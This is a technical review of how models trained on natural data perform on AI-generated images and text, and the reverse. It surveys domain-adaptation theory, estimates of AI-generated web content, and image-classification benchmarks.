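# Natural-synthetic out-of-distribution generalisation: how models trained on natural data handle AI-generated content, and the reverse

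## The four combinations of natural and synthetic data

Natural-synthetic out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a model trained on natural data to work on synthetic data, or the reverse. Natural data means photographs, recordings and text made without a generative model. Synthetic data means text, images or video produced by a generative model, which is called the item's generator. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) similarly separates the output of generative models fitted to real observations from the output of hand-specified equations or simulations. Pictures from a game engine belong with the simulations, and count as rendered data rather than synthetic data.

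Search engines now index human-written pages alongside generated ones, and developers train models on photographs, generated images or a mixture. A model with a low error rate on natural data may still have a high error rate on synthetic data, and vice versa.

### Training distribution, test distribution and covariate shift

Machine-learning theory treats a training set as a sample from a probability distribution over inputs and labels, called the training distribution. The inputs on which people evaluate or use the finished model come from the test distribution. If the two distributions match, the model's error rate on fresh examples from the training distribution is a good guide to its error rate in use. The problem of out-of-distribution generalisation arises when they differ. *Contextures* (2025) describes it as whether a model trained on one distribution still performs well on another.

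The simplest kind of difference is covariate shift. Write x for an input, y for its label, P for the training distribution and Q for the test distribution. Covariate shift means that

P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y | x) = Q(y | x).

In this kind of shift, the inputs change but the rule that maps them to labels stays the same. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language processing, describes it as the shift that researchers consider most often, and notes that the conditional probability P(y | x) describes the task. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example close to the subject of this report, in which a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs is then given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the rule holds, but few of the cartoon's pixels resemble anything in the training set.

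The natural-synthetic shift is the difference between the distributions of natural and synthetic data for the same task. For many tasks it is plausibly a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y | x), stays the same. A generated picture of a cat, for example, is still labelled "cat". For other tasks it is a concept shift, in which P(y | x) differs between the sources. If the task is to decide whether a flood really happened, a photograph of a flooded street and a generated picture of one need different answers even where they look alike. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the covariate-shift assumption is useful only if P(y | x) is stable. For natural and synthetic data, that needs to be checked for each task.

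### The four regimes

Most of the evidence concerns a few types of model. A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text or an image, with similar lists for items with similar meanings. A retriever ranks documents or images by scoring their relevance to a query, often by comparing embeddings. A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a projector turns those numbers into tokens, the units of text that the language model processes. Developers often adapt such models to a particular job by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples.

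Two training sources and two test sources give four combinations, or regimes, written with the training source first:

- **Natural-to-natural.** A classifier trained on photographs of birds names the bird in a walker's snapshot.
- **Natural-to-synthetic.** A vision-language model trained on photographs describes a generated advertisement to a blind reader.
- **Synthetic-to-natural.** A clinic trains a classifier on generated pictures of skin conditions, because patients' photographs are private, and then uses it on patients.
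- **Synthetic-to-synthetic.** A language model fine-tuned on another chatbot's answers summarises a page of generated product reviews.

The scheme comes from *AIGCs Confuse AI Too* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an ACM Multimedia conference paper on how vision-language models describe generated images. Its conclusion lists the four scenarios and uses the term "Natural-Synthetic O.O.D." for the two in which a model is trained on one kind of data and applied to the other. Gao and colleagues regard natural-to-natural as the main focus of existing research, and expect synthetic-to-natural to grow. Their example of the latter is ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations widely used to train other language models. They think even a model meant only for synthetic inputs should probably be trained on some natural data.

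Suppose a team trains two classifiers on the same categories, one on photographs and one on generated images, and tests each on both kinds of image.

| Training source | Error on natural test | Error on synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10% | 16% |
| Synthetic | 24% | 6% |

The top row compares test sources for the classifier trained on photographs, whose error rate is 6 points higher on generated images than on photographs. This is the comparison a company needs when deciding whether its existing model can cope with generated uploads. The left column compares training sources on the same test photographs, where training on generated images instead of photographs raises the error rate by 14 points. A laboratory considering whether generated images could replace photographs in training needs this comparison, with training sets that match in size and in the categories they cover. Comparing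 10% with 6% doesn't answer either question, because both the training source and the test source have changed.

A single row can also be misleading, because the generated test images might be harder for any model, in which case the extra 6 points would have nothing to do with unfamiliarity. The bottom row is evidence against this, since the other classifier gets only 6% of the same images wrong. If the two test sets differed only in difficulty, both classifiers would do worse on the same one, by about the same margin. Subtracting the sum of the two uncrossed error rates from the sum of the two crossed ones gives one measure of the mismatch: (16 + 24) − (10 + 6) = 24 points. The result would be zero if test difficulty and training data quality had purely additive effects on the error rate.

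### How the crossed regimes arise

Models trained on natural data encounter synthetic data because so much of it is now online. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest estimate for text. The team sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran one AI-text detector on every page and a second on the English pages. Because detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, the team estimated the error rates from labelled texts and from pages crawled before 2022, then corrected the totals. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It ranged from 11.6% on the sites most central to the web's network of links to 27.5% on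 the least central, which are mostly the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals.

That figure covers both old and new pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that roughly 35% of newly published sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They drew 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive, took the earliest saved copy of each page, and ran a detector on its longest paragraph if that paragraph was in English and had at least 100 words.

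In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English pages crawled in July 2026, and in 35% of pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a date, according to the methodology that Pew Research Center published with the study, so the 35% figure describes dated pages rather than all new pages.

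Pew's figure of 10% is much lower than the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues give for English pages a month later, although both teams used Common Crawl and the same open detector. Some of the gap must come from method. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and corrected for generated pages that the detectors miss, whereas the Pew figure is simply the share of pages flagged. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, and the share of existing English pages that are generated is best treated as uncertain by a factor of about three. Both teams found that the share is rising.

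The only estimates for images cover small parts of the web and can't be generalised to the whole. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) classed 12.33% of the images in election posts on X as AI-generated, compared with about 1% of the texts. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found synthetic imagery in about a quarter of the top 30 search results on TikTok and about 4.9% of those on Instagram, in searches from Spain, Germany and Poland. Dolezal and colleagues say web-scale studies of media other than text are still urgently needed.

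The synthetic-to-natural combination arises when developers choose to train on synthetic data. Abdel-Azim and colleagues trace synthetic data back to privacy protection, where an analyst receives generated records in place of real ones, such as medical files, that the holder cannot release. Analysts now also use it to enlarge small datasets, add cases of a rare outcome, make a training set fairer, imitate a population for which they lack data and fill in missing values. Generated images also save labelling costs, because the prompt, such as "a red car", serves as the label. In all these uses the target is still the real population. A clinic's patients, for example, are natural data even if the classifier was trained on synthetic records. Errors in the generator pass into the model, and tests on more output from the same generator don't reveal them. Abdel-Azim and colleagues warn that analysts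 who pool generated and real records as if they were the same can get biased results.

### Counterpart pairs

Comparing a random set of photographs with a random set of generated images mixes the effect of the source with the effects of everything else that differs between them. Dolezal and colleagues found, for instance, that sites classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted scored about twice as high for positive sentiment as other sites (0.70 against 0.34). That difference might reflect how language models write or which kinds of site use them. To separate the two, researchers build counterpart pairs, each with a natural item and a synthetic item meant to have the same meaning, so that only the source differs. For text, a language model rewrites a human passage. For images, a model captions a photograph and a generator makes a new image from the caption. They then test one model on both items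 in each pair, which gives the row comparison in the table with the content held constant.

The design depends on how well the pairs match. The most obvious risk is that the synthetic item loses or gains meaning. *Lacking Data?* (2025), a study of generated images for aerial surveys of muskoxen, shows how often generated images fail to match the prompt. The prompt asked for a herd seen from above against a winter background, and the researchers discarded images with the wrong colours, anatomy, background or viewing angle. With the generator Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, so few images were usable that they stopped at 200.

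Gao and colleagues used several checks to prevent this. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, wrote a caption for each photograph. GPT-3.5 then used human annotations to correct and shorten the caption, since image generators ignore text beyond their prompt limit. Stable Diffusion v1.5 generated several candidate images from each caption, and the team discarded those in which a segmentation tool, which outlines the objects in a picture, found missing or added objects. From the rest, they kept the images that scored highest on perceived similarity to the original photograph and on image-text match with its annotations. A gap that persists on the filtered pairs is harder to attribute to flawed images, but its size may not be typical, because these pairs are cleaner than the generated images people see online.

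Labels copied from the natural item can also be wrong for the generated one. If a photograph shows three cups and the generated version shows four, but the label is still "three", a model that counts correctly is marked wrong. The experimenter then mistakes the labelling error for a natural-synthetic gap. In the terms used above, a supposed covariate shift has become a change in P(y | x). The risk grows with the number of questions per item. One of the two test sets that Gao and colleagues converted has 9,000 annotations for 500 images, or 18 per image. A filter that counts objects will not detect that a dog has gone from sitting to standing.

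A natural-synthetic pair with the same meaning can still differ in format, length or resolution. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) counts JPEG compression and low colour saturation as covariate shifts in their own right, so a test of compressed photographs against freshly generated, uncompressed images would measure the effect of compression as well as source. In text, the usual confounder is length. Visokay and colleagues found that detectors are weakest on short passages and that web pages have grown longer since 2019. Because this growth would raise the measured share of generated text even if the true share stayed the same, they estimated error rates separately for short, medium and long pages. A paired experiment can avoid these differences more easily by saving both images in the same format and at the same size, and by keeping the rewritten passage to the length of the original.

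### Where the regimes blur

Placing a model in one of the four regimes requires knowing what it was trained on, which is often doubtful when the data was scraped from the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem for CLIP, a model that computes matching embeddings for images and captions. CLIP had a reputation for handling sketches and paintings well, even though they were supposedly outside its training distribution. The team sorted LAION-200M, a web-scraped collection of about 200 million images, by style and found that at least 7.9% of it, around 16 million images, consisted of such renditions. When they trained CLIP on natural images only, it did noticeably worse on renditions. Much of its apparent generalisation had come from seeing similar images in training, which they call domain contamination.

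Their renditions are not generated images, and their natural class admits high-quality renders, so the numbers do not transfer to the natural-synthetic case, but the mechanism does. The same collection also contains generated images, and a model trained on a recent crawl has probably seen a good deal of synthetic data already. A small gap between its natural and synthetic test scores could then mean that it generalises well, or that the test was never really natural-to-synthetic. Natural data can also contaminate synthetic training sets. *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?* (2022) used synthetic versions of ImageNet and COCO, two standard photograph collections, to simulate the pollution of future training sets. The generator had been trained on a web collection that included some ImageNet and COCO photographs, so a classifier trained on its output would have learned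 indirectly from those photographs.

The label "synthetic" is loose as well. The web estimates include human drafts edited by a language model, which fit neither definition cleanly. The label also covers many generators, which keep changing. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested three purpose-built detectors and three vision-language models on about 21,700 images from 2023 to 2025, half of them generated. The systems caught a steadily smaller share of the generated images over those years, while false alarms on authentic images stayed roughly level. The marks the detectors had learned to look for were fainter or absent in the newer images, so an error rate measured on one generator's images in 2023 may be a poor guide to the error rate on another's in 2026.

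## When success on one source guarantees success on the other

A clinic that trained a skin classifier on generated pictures can easily measure its error rate on more generated pictures, but it needs some assurance about patients' photographs. Domain adaptation, a branch of learning theory, covers when error measured on one distribution can provide assurance about error on another. Its theorists call the training distribution the source domain and the test distribution the target domain. They mostly had other shifts in mind, such as a spam filter that moves to a new user's email, but the theorems hold for any pair of distributions. From here on, P is the natural distribution and Q the synthetic one, whichever supplies the training data.

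### The classical bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, begin with a fixed set of classifiers, the hypothesis class H. It might contain every network that one architecture can express. For any classifier h in H they prove that

target error of h ≤ source-domain error of h + ½d + λ,

plus a correction for finite samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

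The clinic already knows the source-domain error. The divergence d measures how much the two domains differ, based on how often classifiers in H disagree with each other. Each pair of classifiers has a disagreement rate in each domain, and ½d is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the sum of the best joint classifier's errors on the two domains, where the best joint classifier is the member of H with the lowest such sum.

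The proof uses the fact that h can be wrong on the target domain only where the best joint classifier is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there is within ½d of their disagreement rate on the source domain, which is at most the sum of their source error rates. Adding these up gives the bound.

A large λ means that no classifier in H does well on both domains, so a low error in one is no reason to expect a low error in the other. Concept shift can make λ large. In the flood example from the previous section, a classifier that only looks for water has to fail on either the photographs or the generated pictures, because the right answers differ. Enlarging H can never raise λ, and might lower it here by adding a network that also detects traces of the generator. But enlarging H can never lower d, and tends to raise it, because the larger class contains functions that react differently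 to the two sources.

Estimating d takes no labels. Ben-David and colleagues show that a divergence of this kind can be computed by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. The fewer mistakes the classifier makes, the larger the divergence. Suppose it is wrong on 1% of photographs and 1% of generated images, and that H is rich enough for two of its members to disagree exactly where the classifier outputs "generated". Then ½d is at least 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The bound therefore allows a target error at least 98 percentage points above the source error, so it provides no useful guarantee.

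Estimating λ requires labels from the target domain, which the clinic lacks. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 bounds of this kind and found that none of the papers proposing them had computed the whole bound. Most of the bounds include λ or a similar term. They then computed four bounds for neural networks on a digit task and an X-ray task, both set up so that the theory's assumptions held. All four exceeded 100% error. Some became informative once they used part of the training data to fix a starting point for the analysis, but the tightest bound they could compute from observable data relied on the assumption that the training domain covers the target domain. Much of the looseness came from the terms for finite samples, so a useless bound doesn't show that the model is bad.

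### Why covariate shift is not enough

A classifier can fail to transfer between two sources even when the labelling rule is the same for both and the sources closely resemble each other. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove this with numbered points spaced at small equal intervals on a line. Q is spread evenly over the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and P over the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. The classifiers are cut-offs that assign 1 to everything below some value and 0 to everything above.

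Any stretch of the line contains about as many odd points as even ones, so the divergence is tiny, and it shrinks further as the points move closer together. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both domains, so none can have conflicting labels. Yet the cut-off that is perfect on Q assigns 0 everywhere and is wrong on essentially all of P. Transfer fails because λ is close to its maximum of 1 for this pair.

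The theorem holds for any learning algorithm, even with unlimited labelled examples from Q and unlimited unlabelled examples from P. Two possible worlds can agree on every label in Q and disagree on every label in P. The learner's data are the same in both, so it produces the same classifier, and that classifier's error rates on P in the two worlds add up to 100%. In at least one of them, the error rate is therefore at least 50%. A companion theorem shows that covariate shift with a small λ also fails to guarantee success if the divergence is large. A small divergence and a small λ are sufficient together, with or without covariate shift.

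The paper also examines an obvious remedy, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the target domain. For instance, a team could give more weight to its most photograph-like generated images. In one of the paper's constructions, re-weighting cuts the target error from 100% to almost zero, but in another, where the target labels are flipped, it raises the error from zero to almost 100%. The divergence is the same in both constructions and λ is small in both, so the team could not use either quantity to tell which case it was in.

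Another remedy is to train the network to form similar internal representations of the two domains. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which many algorithms of this kind minimise their training objective but have arbitrarily bad target error. The paper points out that the classical bounds do not require the domains to share any inputs. Later work on natural and synthetic data has made shared inputs a central requirement.

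### When synthetic data covers natural data

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, analyse a binary classifier trained on Q and used on P. They assume covariate shift throughout. Their results depend on each distribution's support, the set of inputs to which it gives probability.

The favourable case is the one in which Q covers P, so that every region with some probability under P also has some under Q. The density ratio of an input is its probability density under P divided by its density under Q. If no input has a ratio above some number M, a mistake that is rare on synthetic data can be at most M times as common on natural data. Odunlami and colleagues combine this with a standard learning bound. Write excess error for the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier. Then, with high probability,

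excess error on P ≤ constant × √(M × (a + rₙ)).

Here a is an approximation term for how far the network class falls short of the true label probabilities, and rₙ is a sampling term that shrinks as 1/√n for n synthetic training examples. Apart from M, the bound is the same as for a classifier trained and tested on synthetic data, so the guarantee improves with n at the same rate. But if M doubles, keeping the sampling part of the guarantee unchanged takes four times as many examples, and adding examples never reduces a. A weaker version of the theorem lets the ratio grow without limit in places, as long as a suitable average of it stays finite, but the guaranteed rate is slower.

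The team checked this case with natural data spread over a ring and synthetic data spread over a disk that contains the ring. They trained small networks on each, with 100 random starts, and tested all of them on the ring. Error fell at a comparable rate for both training sources. With few examples, though, the networks trained on the disk varied much more from run to run, because a small sample from the disk may by chance leave parts of the ring almost empty. The team advises planning for far more synthetic examples than one would need of natural ones, which is usually feasible.

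### When part of the natural data is uncovered

A small example shows what changes when coverage fails. Suppose that natural images of some animal fall into three regions, where C contains animals half hidden by branches, which the generator never draws. A classifier trained on synthetic images has these error rates:

| Region | Share of P | Share of Q | Density ratio | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
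| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 2% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 10% |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | infinite | unknown |

Its synthetic error is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. On natural data, A and B contribute 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4%. Region C adds between 0 points, if the classifier gets every hidden animal right, and 20 points, if it gets every one wrong. The natural error is therefore between 4% and 24%, while the synthetic error is 3.6% regardless. Another million synthetic images would make the 3.6% estimate more precise but would not narrow the range for the natural error.

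Odunlami and colleagues prove the general version, which is that a sufficiently expressive network class contains a classifier that is almost optimal on Q and almost as wrong as possible on the uncovered part of P. No procedure for choosing between models that looks only at synthetic data, including comparing their synthetic error, can distinguish that classifier from a good one.

Very thin coverage is not much better than none in practice. If 0.01 of Q's probability moves from A to C in the example, Q covers P, and the largest density ratio is 0.2/0.01 = 20. A synthetic test set of 1,000 images would contain about ten from C, and a classifier that failed on all ten would have a synthetic error only one percentage point higher than one that got them right. Ben-David and Urner prove a related result about sample sizes in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. Even under very strong assumptions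 about how the two domains relate, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and the number of possible photographs is enormous.

### When nothing is covered

In the extreme case, the two supports are disjoint, which makes the distributions mutually singular. All of P is then uncovered, so by the result above, an expressive class contains a classifier that is near-optimal on synthetic data and near-worst on natural data.

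A model can succeed on one source and fail on the other even when the two sources closely resemble each other. A common measure of resemblance is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. In the odd-and-even example, each point only has to move one step, so the distance can be arbitrarily small while the supports stay disjoint. Suppose that a generator produced only images whose pixel values were all even, and that every photograph was identical to one of these images except that each value was one higher. Nobody could see the difference, and the Wasserstein distance would be tiny, but the two collections would have no images in common. A network that checked whether the values were odd could be right on one collection and wrong on the other.

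That network has to change its answer completely when its input changes invisibly. Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by ruling this out. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. They assume that the classifier's score, whose sign decides the label, is Lipschitz. They assume the same of the true log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities.

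If a classifier gives a synthetic image a score of 3 and that score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, no image within 1.5 units can have a score of the opposite sign. If the true log-odds at the same image is 2 and can change by at most 4 per unit, the more probable label can't change within 0.5 units. The classifier therefore labels the synthetic image correctly, meaning that it chooses the more probable label, and does the same for any natural image within 0.5 units, the smaller of the two distances. Every correctly labelled point in the support of Q has a ball around it with a radius calculated in this way. The excess error on P is at most the probability that a natural image falls outside all of these balls. If the balls cover everything in P, the classifier does as well on natural data as any classifier could, even though the supports of P and Q never touch.

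The radii shrink to zero near the boundary between classes, where either function is close to zero, so the guarantee is weakest for ambiguous images. Computing the bound for photographs requires knowing the true log-odds, which nobody does. The bound is more useful as a description of what transfer requires. Natural images must lie close to synthetic images that the classifier labels correctly and confidently, and neither the classifier's output nor the correct label may depend on tiny differences between images.

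A second version of the theorem puts the Wasserstein distance back into the bound, multiplied by a constant that grows with the Lipschitz constants. A stricter Lipschitz limit on the network shrinks that term but also makes the network less able to fit the true labels, so the bound can get worse when the limit is very strict or very loose. Similar terms appear in other work on synthetic training data. *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* (2026) bounds the risk of a classifier trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data, using the Wasserstein distance within each class and the capacity of the model. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) assumes a Lipschitz loss in a related analysis of mixtures, which bears on the best share of synthetic data. In all of this work, a small Wasserstein distance is reassuring only if there is also some limit on how abruptly the functions can change.

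### Which case do real generators fall into?

Odunlami and colleagues paired ImageNet photographs with AI-generated counterparts. They used eight categories, four of big cats and four of bears, with 1,300 photographs each. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct captioned all 10,400 photographs, and four recent generators made images from the captions. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the full set. HunyuanImage 3.0 required so many resources to run that the team stopped at 1,000 images, which makes comparisons with that generator less reliable. The four generators produced 32,200 images in total.

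The team then trained a classifier to separate the photographs from the generated images, one generator and one category at a time. The classifier was built on V-JEPA, a vision model whose training data did not include ImageNet, the source of the photographs. Averaged over categories, it separated the two almost perfectly, although many of the generated images look photorealistic to people.

The test is motivated by the team's proof that two distributions are mutually singular exactly when some function separates them without error over the whole of both distributions. A network that is almost always right on a finite test set does not meet that condition. Suppose there are two types of image, and P puts probability 0.99 on the first and 0.01 on the second, while Q does the reverse. A separator that goes by type is right 99% of the time, but P and Q have the same support. The density ratio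 is never above 99, so the theorem for covered data applies.

Strong separability rules out a useful guarantee from coverage alone, even when it doesn't settle whether the supports overlap. If a separator's true accuracy is 99% on each source, the density ratio must reach at least 99 somewhere. Making up for that in the sampling part of the bound would take nearly 10,000 times as many examples.

Separability also doesn't show that the differences matter for the task. A separator may tell the two sources apart by traces of compression, resizing or fine texture, which put them in different parts of pixel space without changing how anyone would recognise a bear. A separator trained on one generator may also fail on another.

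In its second experiment, the team built the bad classifier that the theorem describes by training a network on synthetic images with correct labels and photographs with inverted labels. The network reached 0.5% error on synthetic images and 99.25% on photographs. The team sees this as further evidence that the supports are mostly separate, because the correct and inverted labels would eventually conflict in any region that both sources covered. With a sample of this size, a thin overlap might produce too few conflicts to notice, so the experiment has the same ambiguity as the separation test. The experiment does show that a classifier can be nearly perfect on the output of modern generators and nearly always wrong on the photographs they recreated.

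### Why ordinary training does better

To build that classifier, the team had to train the network on deliberately mislabelled photographs. A developer training only on synthetic data would not use photographs. The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not whether normal training ever produces one.

A two-dimensional experiment gives some idea of what normal training does. The team started with identical natural and synthetic distributions and moved the synthetic one away in steps. When they moved it across the boundary between the classes, one class disappeared from the training data, and the error on natural data rose almost immediately to chance level. When they moved it along the boundary, both classes stayed in the training data, and the typical network still performed well above chance even after the supports no longer overlapped, though results varied widely between runs. The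 distance between the distributions mattered less than whether the synthetic data still showed where the class boundary was.

For images, the team trained 90 networks from 14 architecture families from scratch on synthetic data only, then tested each on held-out synthetic images and on photographs. For each generator, networks with lower error on synthetic images also tended to have lower error on photographs. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, where a linear fit on one error rate explained 92% of the variation in the other (r² = 0.92). The team credits the inductive biases of neural networks, meaning the tendency of training to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, but leaves open why those biases help here.

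A correlation like this helps much more with choosing between models than with predicting how good the chosen one is. If every network's real error were 10 points plus twice its synthetic error, r² would be 1, but a network with 2% synthetic error would still be wrong on 14% of photographs. The 90 networks also span very different designs, some of them presumably poor at any image task, and a wide range of quality makes a correlation look stronger than it would among the few best candidates. Odunlami and colleagues themselves call synthetic test error an unreliable proxy and recommend using natural data for validation and model selection.

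The same pattern appears in other shifts. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that accuracy on the training distribution correlated strongly with accuracy on a shifted one for photographs, satellite images and wildlife-camera images, across architectures and training set sizes. The correlations were tighter than domain-adaptation theory would suggest, though they were weaker on some artificially corrupted images and on a set of tissue slides. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the label, can turn the correlation negative, so that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution have lower accuracy on the shifted one.

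*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies provenance shift, in which the link between an example's source and its label changes after training. This failure could easily arise when a training set mixes photographs with generated images. For instance, if a developer used a generator mainly to add cases of a rare disease, the generator's traces would predict the disease in training but not in the clinic. Across five runs with different random seeds, accuracy on the worst-served group in training did not strongly correlate with the same measure after the shift. The strength of the link between source and label in the training data predicted that later accuracy much better.

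Even where a line exists, calibrating it takes labelled data from the target distribution, as *STAMP* (2026) points out. STAMP's method avoids this by using paired images from the training domain, but it ranks models without estimating their error rates. A clinic that has to decide whether its classifier is good enough to use would therefore find it hard to do without a few hundred labelled photographs.

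### With the sources swapped

The classical bound and the impossibility theorems hold whichever distribution is the natural one, so they apply equally to a classifier trained on photographs and tested on generated images. Swapping the two domains doesn't even change the divergence or λ, since both are symmetric in the two domains.

Coverage does change, because for natural-to-synthetic use the natural data has to cover the synthetic data. The relevant ratio is now the density under Q divided by the density under P. In the three-region example, this ratio is 1.6 for A, about 0.67 for B and zero for C, so the natural data covers everything the generator produces. A classifier's mistakes on C don't affect its synthetic error, which is at most 1.6 times its natural error. Natural data would always cover the output of a generator that produced only a subset of what cameras record. But real generators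 also produce things that no camera has recorded, such as hands with six fingers, and a classifier trained on photographs has no guarantee on those.

Separability counts against coverage in both directions, because the same function separates photographs from generated images whichever the model was trained on. The near-perfect separation that Odunlami and colleagues measured therefore makes a strong guarantee from coverage just as unlikely when a model trained on photographs is used on generated images. The Lipschitz argument also applies in this direction, with the balls drawn around correctly labelled photographs.

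All 90 networks learned from synthetic images, so their correlated errors, though encouraging, are evidence only about synthetic-to-natural use. Networks trained on photographs might show the same pattern, and the work of Miller and colleagues on other shifts makes that plausible, but establishing it would take separate measurements. The advice to compensate with more data is also less useful for networks trained on photographs, since extra photographs cost far more than extra generated images.

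## Classifiers trained on natural data that meet generated images and text

In published tests, classifiers trained on photographs have correctly identified the object in 8% to 97% of generated images. Most of that variation comes from how researchers chose the test images. For text, the result depends mainly on whether the training set contained generated text and how that text was labelled.

### An early test of image recognisers

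Borji (2022), in *How good are deep models in understanding the generated images?*, collected 1,862 DALL-E 2 and Midjourney pictures from Twitter posts and Google searches. He kept only good-quality, recognisable pictures in 17 categories, such as elephant, pizza and tractor, and tested ten ImageNet-trained networks on them. The best network, which had also trained on billions of social media images, named the object in about 60% of the pictures, compared with 85.4% of ImageNet's validation photographs. The scoring was lenient, since "wall clock" counted as correct for "clock", so 60% is, if anything, an overestimate.

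The 25-point gap does not isolate the effect of using generated images instead of photographs. The ImageNet figure is an average over 1,000 categories, and Borji gives no figure for photographs of his 17 categories. The generated images also included drawings, unusual objects and scenes with several objects, which the networks often misclassified. Accuracy varied greatly by category. All ten networks classified about 90% of the pretzels correctly, while the best network scored below 40% on kites, turtles, squirrels, sunglasses and helmets. It often misclassified kites as parachutes, balloons or umbrellas, though Borji acknowledges that people also find some of the kites hard to recognise.

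Borji ran a smaller test with OFA, a model that answers questions about pictures. OFA correctly answered 77.3% of 241 yes-or-no questions about 50 generated images, compared with 94.7% on a standard set of questions about photographs. Borji suspected that the main reason for the lower score was that the training data lacked scenes such as an astronaut riding a horse, though his questions may also have been harder.

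Borji could not tell whether the low scores came from faults in the images or from the classifiers' failure to generalise, although his inspection suggested the latter. He proposed training a classifier on generated images and testing it on other generated images (the bottom row of the table in the first section). A high score would show that the images are recognisable.

### ImageNet-D and the effect of selection

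*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 4,835 generated images designed to be hard. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew objects from 113 categories with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, using prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". The object named in the prompt served as the label. The set includes only images that four chosen models all got wrong and in which human checkers found the object recognisable.

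Models that were not used in the selection also did badly on it. The accuracy of ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet classifier, fell from 67.7% on ImageNet to 12.6%. One version of CLIP fell from 68.0% to 21.9%.

Two other measurements in the same paper show that these drops are weak evidence of how models handle generated images in general. Before the selection, the team ran a larger version of CLIP on the whole pool. It classified 94% to 96% of the generated images correctly, depending on whether the prompt varied the background, texture or material, but only 74.6% of ImageNet photographs. The average generated image was therefore easier for this model than the average photograph, even though many of the generated scenes were odd, such as a bench in a swimming pool. This version of CLIP was also one of the four models used for selection, so the whole benchmark comes from the 4% to 6% of images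 that it got wrong.

The team applied the same selection to ImageNet photographs. The smaller CLIP classified 11.1% of the selected photographs correctly, about half its score on the selected generated images. Two vision-language models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, also scored lower on the photographs, by 8 and 7 points. Some of the photographs may have wrong labels, since selecting shared failures also selects labelling errors, and the paper describes a human check only for the generated images. The comparison therefore gives no sign that hard generated images are harder than hard photographs, but it does not prove that the generated images are easier.

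Selecting the images that models fail on also makes faulty generated images a serious problem, because it raises their share. If 2 of every 100 images in a pool do not show the object in the prompt, and the models fail on those 2 and on 3 sound ones, the faulty images make up 2% of the pool but 40% of the failures. Without the human check, a benchmark built from failures would partly measure the generator's mistakes.

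### GenSyn10

*GenSyn10* (Khan, Anwar and Hassan, 2026) tested classifiers on generated images that had not been chosen because classifiers got them wrong. Its dataset copies the design of CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels in ten categories, such as cat and ship. FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512, all released in late 2025, each generated 20,000 images.

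Each prompt followed a template that specified the type of object, its action, the setting, the camera angle and the lighting, and ended by asking for a single main subject, natural colours and sharp focus. A fifth of the prompts added a difficulty, such as slight motion blur or a partly hidden object. The team generated the images at 512 × 512 pixels and shrank them to CIFAR-10's size.

In one test, 17 networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs were all less accurate on generated images than on CIFAR-10's test photographs, by 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points. Swin-Base did best on the generated images, classifying 96.86% correctly, and the small network MNASNet did worst, at 74.32%. Swin-Base's accuracy fell by only about 2 points, but its error rate rose from 1.17% to 3.14%. Across the 17 networks, the error rate was 1.4 to 2.7 times as high on generated images as on the test photographs.

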